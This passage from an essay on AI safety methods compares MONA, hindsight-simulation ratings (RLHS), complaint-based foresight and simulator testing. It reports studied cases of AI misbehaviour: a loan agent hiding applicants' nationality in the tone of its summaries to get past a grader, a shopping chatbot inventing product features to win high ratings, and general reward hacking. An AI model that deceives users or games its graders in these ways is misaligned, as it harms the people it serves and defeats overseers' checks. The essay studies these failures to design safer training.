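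The ceiling on performance is higher than Silver and Sutton's description suggests, because an overseer can recognise a good step without having thought of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the result an expert would get by taking over after the step, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the agent has three options, with invented values:

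| First step | Result if the expert continues | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's usual choice | 6 | 6 |
| A step the expert overlooked | 8 | 8 |
| A step that only a stronger player could use | 3 | 12 |

The MONA agent takes the second option and beats the expert. An ordinary agent with enough experience would find the third option, which resembles AlphaGo's move. Byrnes doubts that general AI is possible without long-term goals and considers MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such goals are needed, but wishes they weren't.

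In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they thought people could probably still detect reward hacking and fix it before it did catastrophic harm. They call such fixes "patching", which is close to what Silver and Sutton propose. They say patching requires people to notice the bad behaviour, find a change that removes it, be able to replace the agent, and do all this before serious damage occurs. OpenAI changed its rewards in August 2026, too late to meet the last condition for Hugging Face, though the damage there was far from catastrophic.

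Those changes included graders that assess how an agent completes a task. Farquhar and colleagues warn that grading each step is not enough if earlier steps are still rewarded for the final score. The agent then learns a method that looks acceptable and also scores highly. Their ordinary loan agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, even though a grader assessed the summary. OpenAI's agents could learn something similar if their training also rewards earlier steps for the final score.

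### Ratings after a simulated outcome

A rater can also judge an action better after seeing what it would probably lead to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this on chatbots that give advice. RLHS stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", and in their main example, an online shop, it works as follows:

1. A customer asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot knows their features and the customer does not.
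2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what will happen, supplies the outcome. For instance, the customer discovers that the new television lacks the resolution they needed.
4. A rater who knows the outcome compares this chatbot's service with another's, and training favours the better one.

Language models played the customer, the world model and the rater during training. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on ratings given at the end of the conversation, before the outcome. They measured the real benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

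One small chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to customers was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model predicted the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate to help.

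Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
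| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they knew the outcome. A company that compared them only by first ratings could easily have released the worse one. OpenAI similarly relied on users' early reactions before its April 2025 update.

The purchases were imaginary, though, and a list of features determined whether each one was a success. Predicting the effects of a diet or a change of medication is much harder. The simulation must also run long enough. According to the same paper, if each day counts 1 percent less than the day before, a simulation that stops after N days can miss up to 0.99^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. That is 73 percent after 30 days and 2.5 percent after a year. A longer simulation helps only if its predictions are reasonably accurate at the end.

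The rater also has to see the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report one failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, for a benefit of 770/950, or 0.81. The simulated outcome showed that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper dishwasher would also have met the customer's need. In medicine, a simulation could similarly show that a treatment worked without showing that a safer one existed.

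Farquhar and colleagues criticise RLHS for letting outcomes influence the judgement again. In another version of their loan experiment, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The MONA agent then began hiding the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the copy to make the rewarded decision. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on what happens next.

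Liang and colleagues partly address this by having their world model predict outcomes independently of what the chatbot said, so a false claim about a television doesn't improve the simulated television. But the simulated customer still reads the conversation, and the chatbot can steer their choice, as it did with the dishwasher. RLHS seems better suited to short pieces of advice with well-understood effects, including the flattering replies that MONA can't prevent. MONA is more useful when a capable agent could prepare a hack over many steps.

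### An agent that predicts complaints

Silver and Sutton could reply that the agent can judge its own actions in advance. They suggest giving it a world model that predicts the effects of its actions. Before a health assistant recommends a gym or a podcast, for example, it could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change and what the user would say later. If it predicts that a running plan would lead the user to report a sore knee in three weeks, it can drop the plan today, before the user is hurt.

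This is a serious answer to the timing problem. It also needs no human judge, so it avoids the ceiling that Silver and Sutton object to.

A complaint about one plan can change the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, for plans that nobody has tried. Suppose the agent describes each plan by a few features and predicts its reward by adding up the features' weights, which all start at zero. A user follows a running plan with a sharp increase in effort, gets hurt and complains, which counts as a reward of −10. The agent had predicted 0, so its error is −10, and it changes the weights for "running" and "sharp increase" by a quarter of the error each, to −2.5.

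| Plan | Prediction at first | After one complaint | After many such complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, sharp increase | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Cycling, sharp increase | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Stopping a medicine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is now more cautious about a cycling plan, although no cyclist has complained. It has learned nothing about stopping a medicine, which shares no features with the running plan. Neural networks find their own features and can generalise much better than this, but they also need some connection between the old harm and the new one.

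The agent also needs enough complaints to learn from. Suppose it issues 1,000 plans a day, everyone who is harmed complains, and it needs ten complaints to recognise a new kind of harm:

| Harm | Chance per plan | Delay before a complaint | Time until ten complaints | People harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and quick | 1 in 100 | 1 day | 2 days | 20 |
| Rare and quick | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day | 2.7 years | 10 |
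| Common and slow | 1 in 100 | 5 years | 5 years | about 18,300 |

Learned foresight works very well for the common, quick harm. After two days and 20 injuries, the agent can protect everyone who comes later. It takes years to learn to foresee the rare harm, which matters most if each case is a death. The slow harm has already affected thousands of people when the first one complains. An event such as a regional blackout doesn't fit in the table, because ten blackouts would be intolerable.

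However, a harm that is new to the agent may be familiar to people. Byrnes notes that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would feel good. They have usually learned about addiction from others. An agent built on a language model has been trained on descriptions of many accidents it didn't cause, so it could recognise many dangers the first time it meets them. But ChatGPT had presumably been trained on a lot of medical writing before it advised Bowen Wan, and if her parents are right, that did not protect her. An agent may not use the knowledge in its network when it chooses an action.

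Predicting a complaint is also different from predicting harm. An agent that perfectly predicted the first ratings in the shopping study would have expected a rating of 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot that misled people, and would have had no reason to change it. A better world model could even help an agent find the ways of manipulating feedback that Byrnes warns about. To prevent harm, the agent has to predict what people would think if they knew the full outcome, which is close to what RLHS is meant to measure.

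Planning makes the errors in a world model worse, because the agent picks whichever plan looks best. Suppose it compares 100 equally good plans, and its predictions are typically off by 1 in either direction. The winning plan will look about 2.5 better than it really is. If the model leaves out a danger, the dangerous plan scores too high and the agent is more likely to choose it. Byrnes expects learned values to diverge from the real reward mainly in unfamiliar situations. Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that would never occur to people, so their agents would often be relying on their least reliable predictions.

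### Practice in a simulator before release

An agent can go through disasters safely in a simulator, as in the fishery example. Silver and Sutton describe how simulators helped reinforcement learning agents master board games, video games and data-centre cooling. They also suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material could take its reward from a materials simulator. But they acknowledge that earlier agents did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. This is why they want agents to learn from the world itself.

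Simulation is still valuable for rare harms because it can provide evidence that nobody could collect from real patients or power grids. If an agent completes 3 million independent simulated runs without a disaster, its makers can be about 95 percent confident that the risk per run is below one in a million.

However, the figure applies only to the simulated world. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits something important, and that this omission would make the agent's plan harmful one time in ten. The real risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the limit estimated from the runs. More runs would not reduce this risk. The designers would have to find the missing part, as with the collapse threshold in the fishery model, and they may not know that anything is missing.

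Farquhar and colleagues see an advantage in training an agent in an imperfect simulator, because this gives the agent no incentive to exploit parts of the real world that the simulator lacks. For example, an agent that has only practised on an artificial network has never been rewarded for breaking into a real company's servers. It may still have learned general skills for breaking in, so its makers would need to check what it does on a real network.

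The evidence also goes out of date as the agent changes, as it does with an insulin device that keeps learning. The agent's makers could repeat the 3 million runs before each update, but this would lengthen the correction lag.
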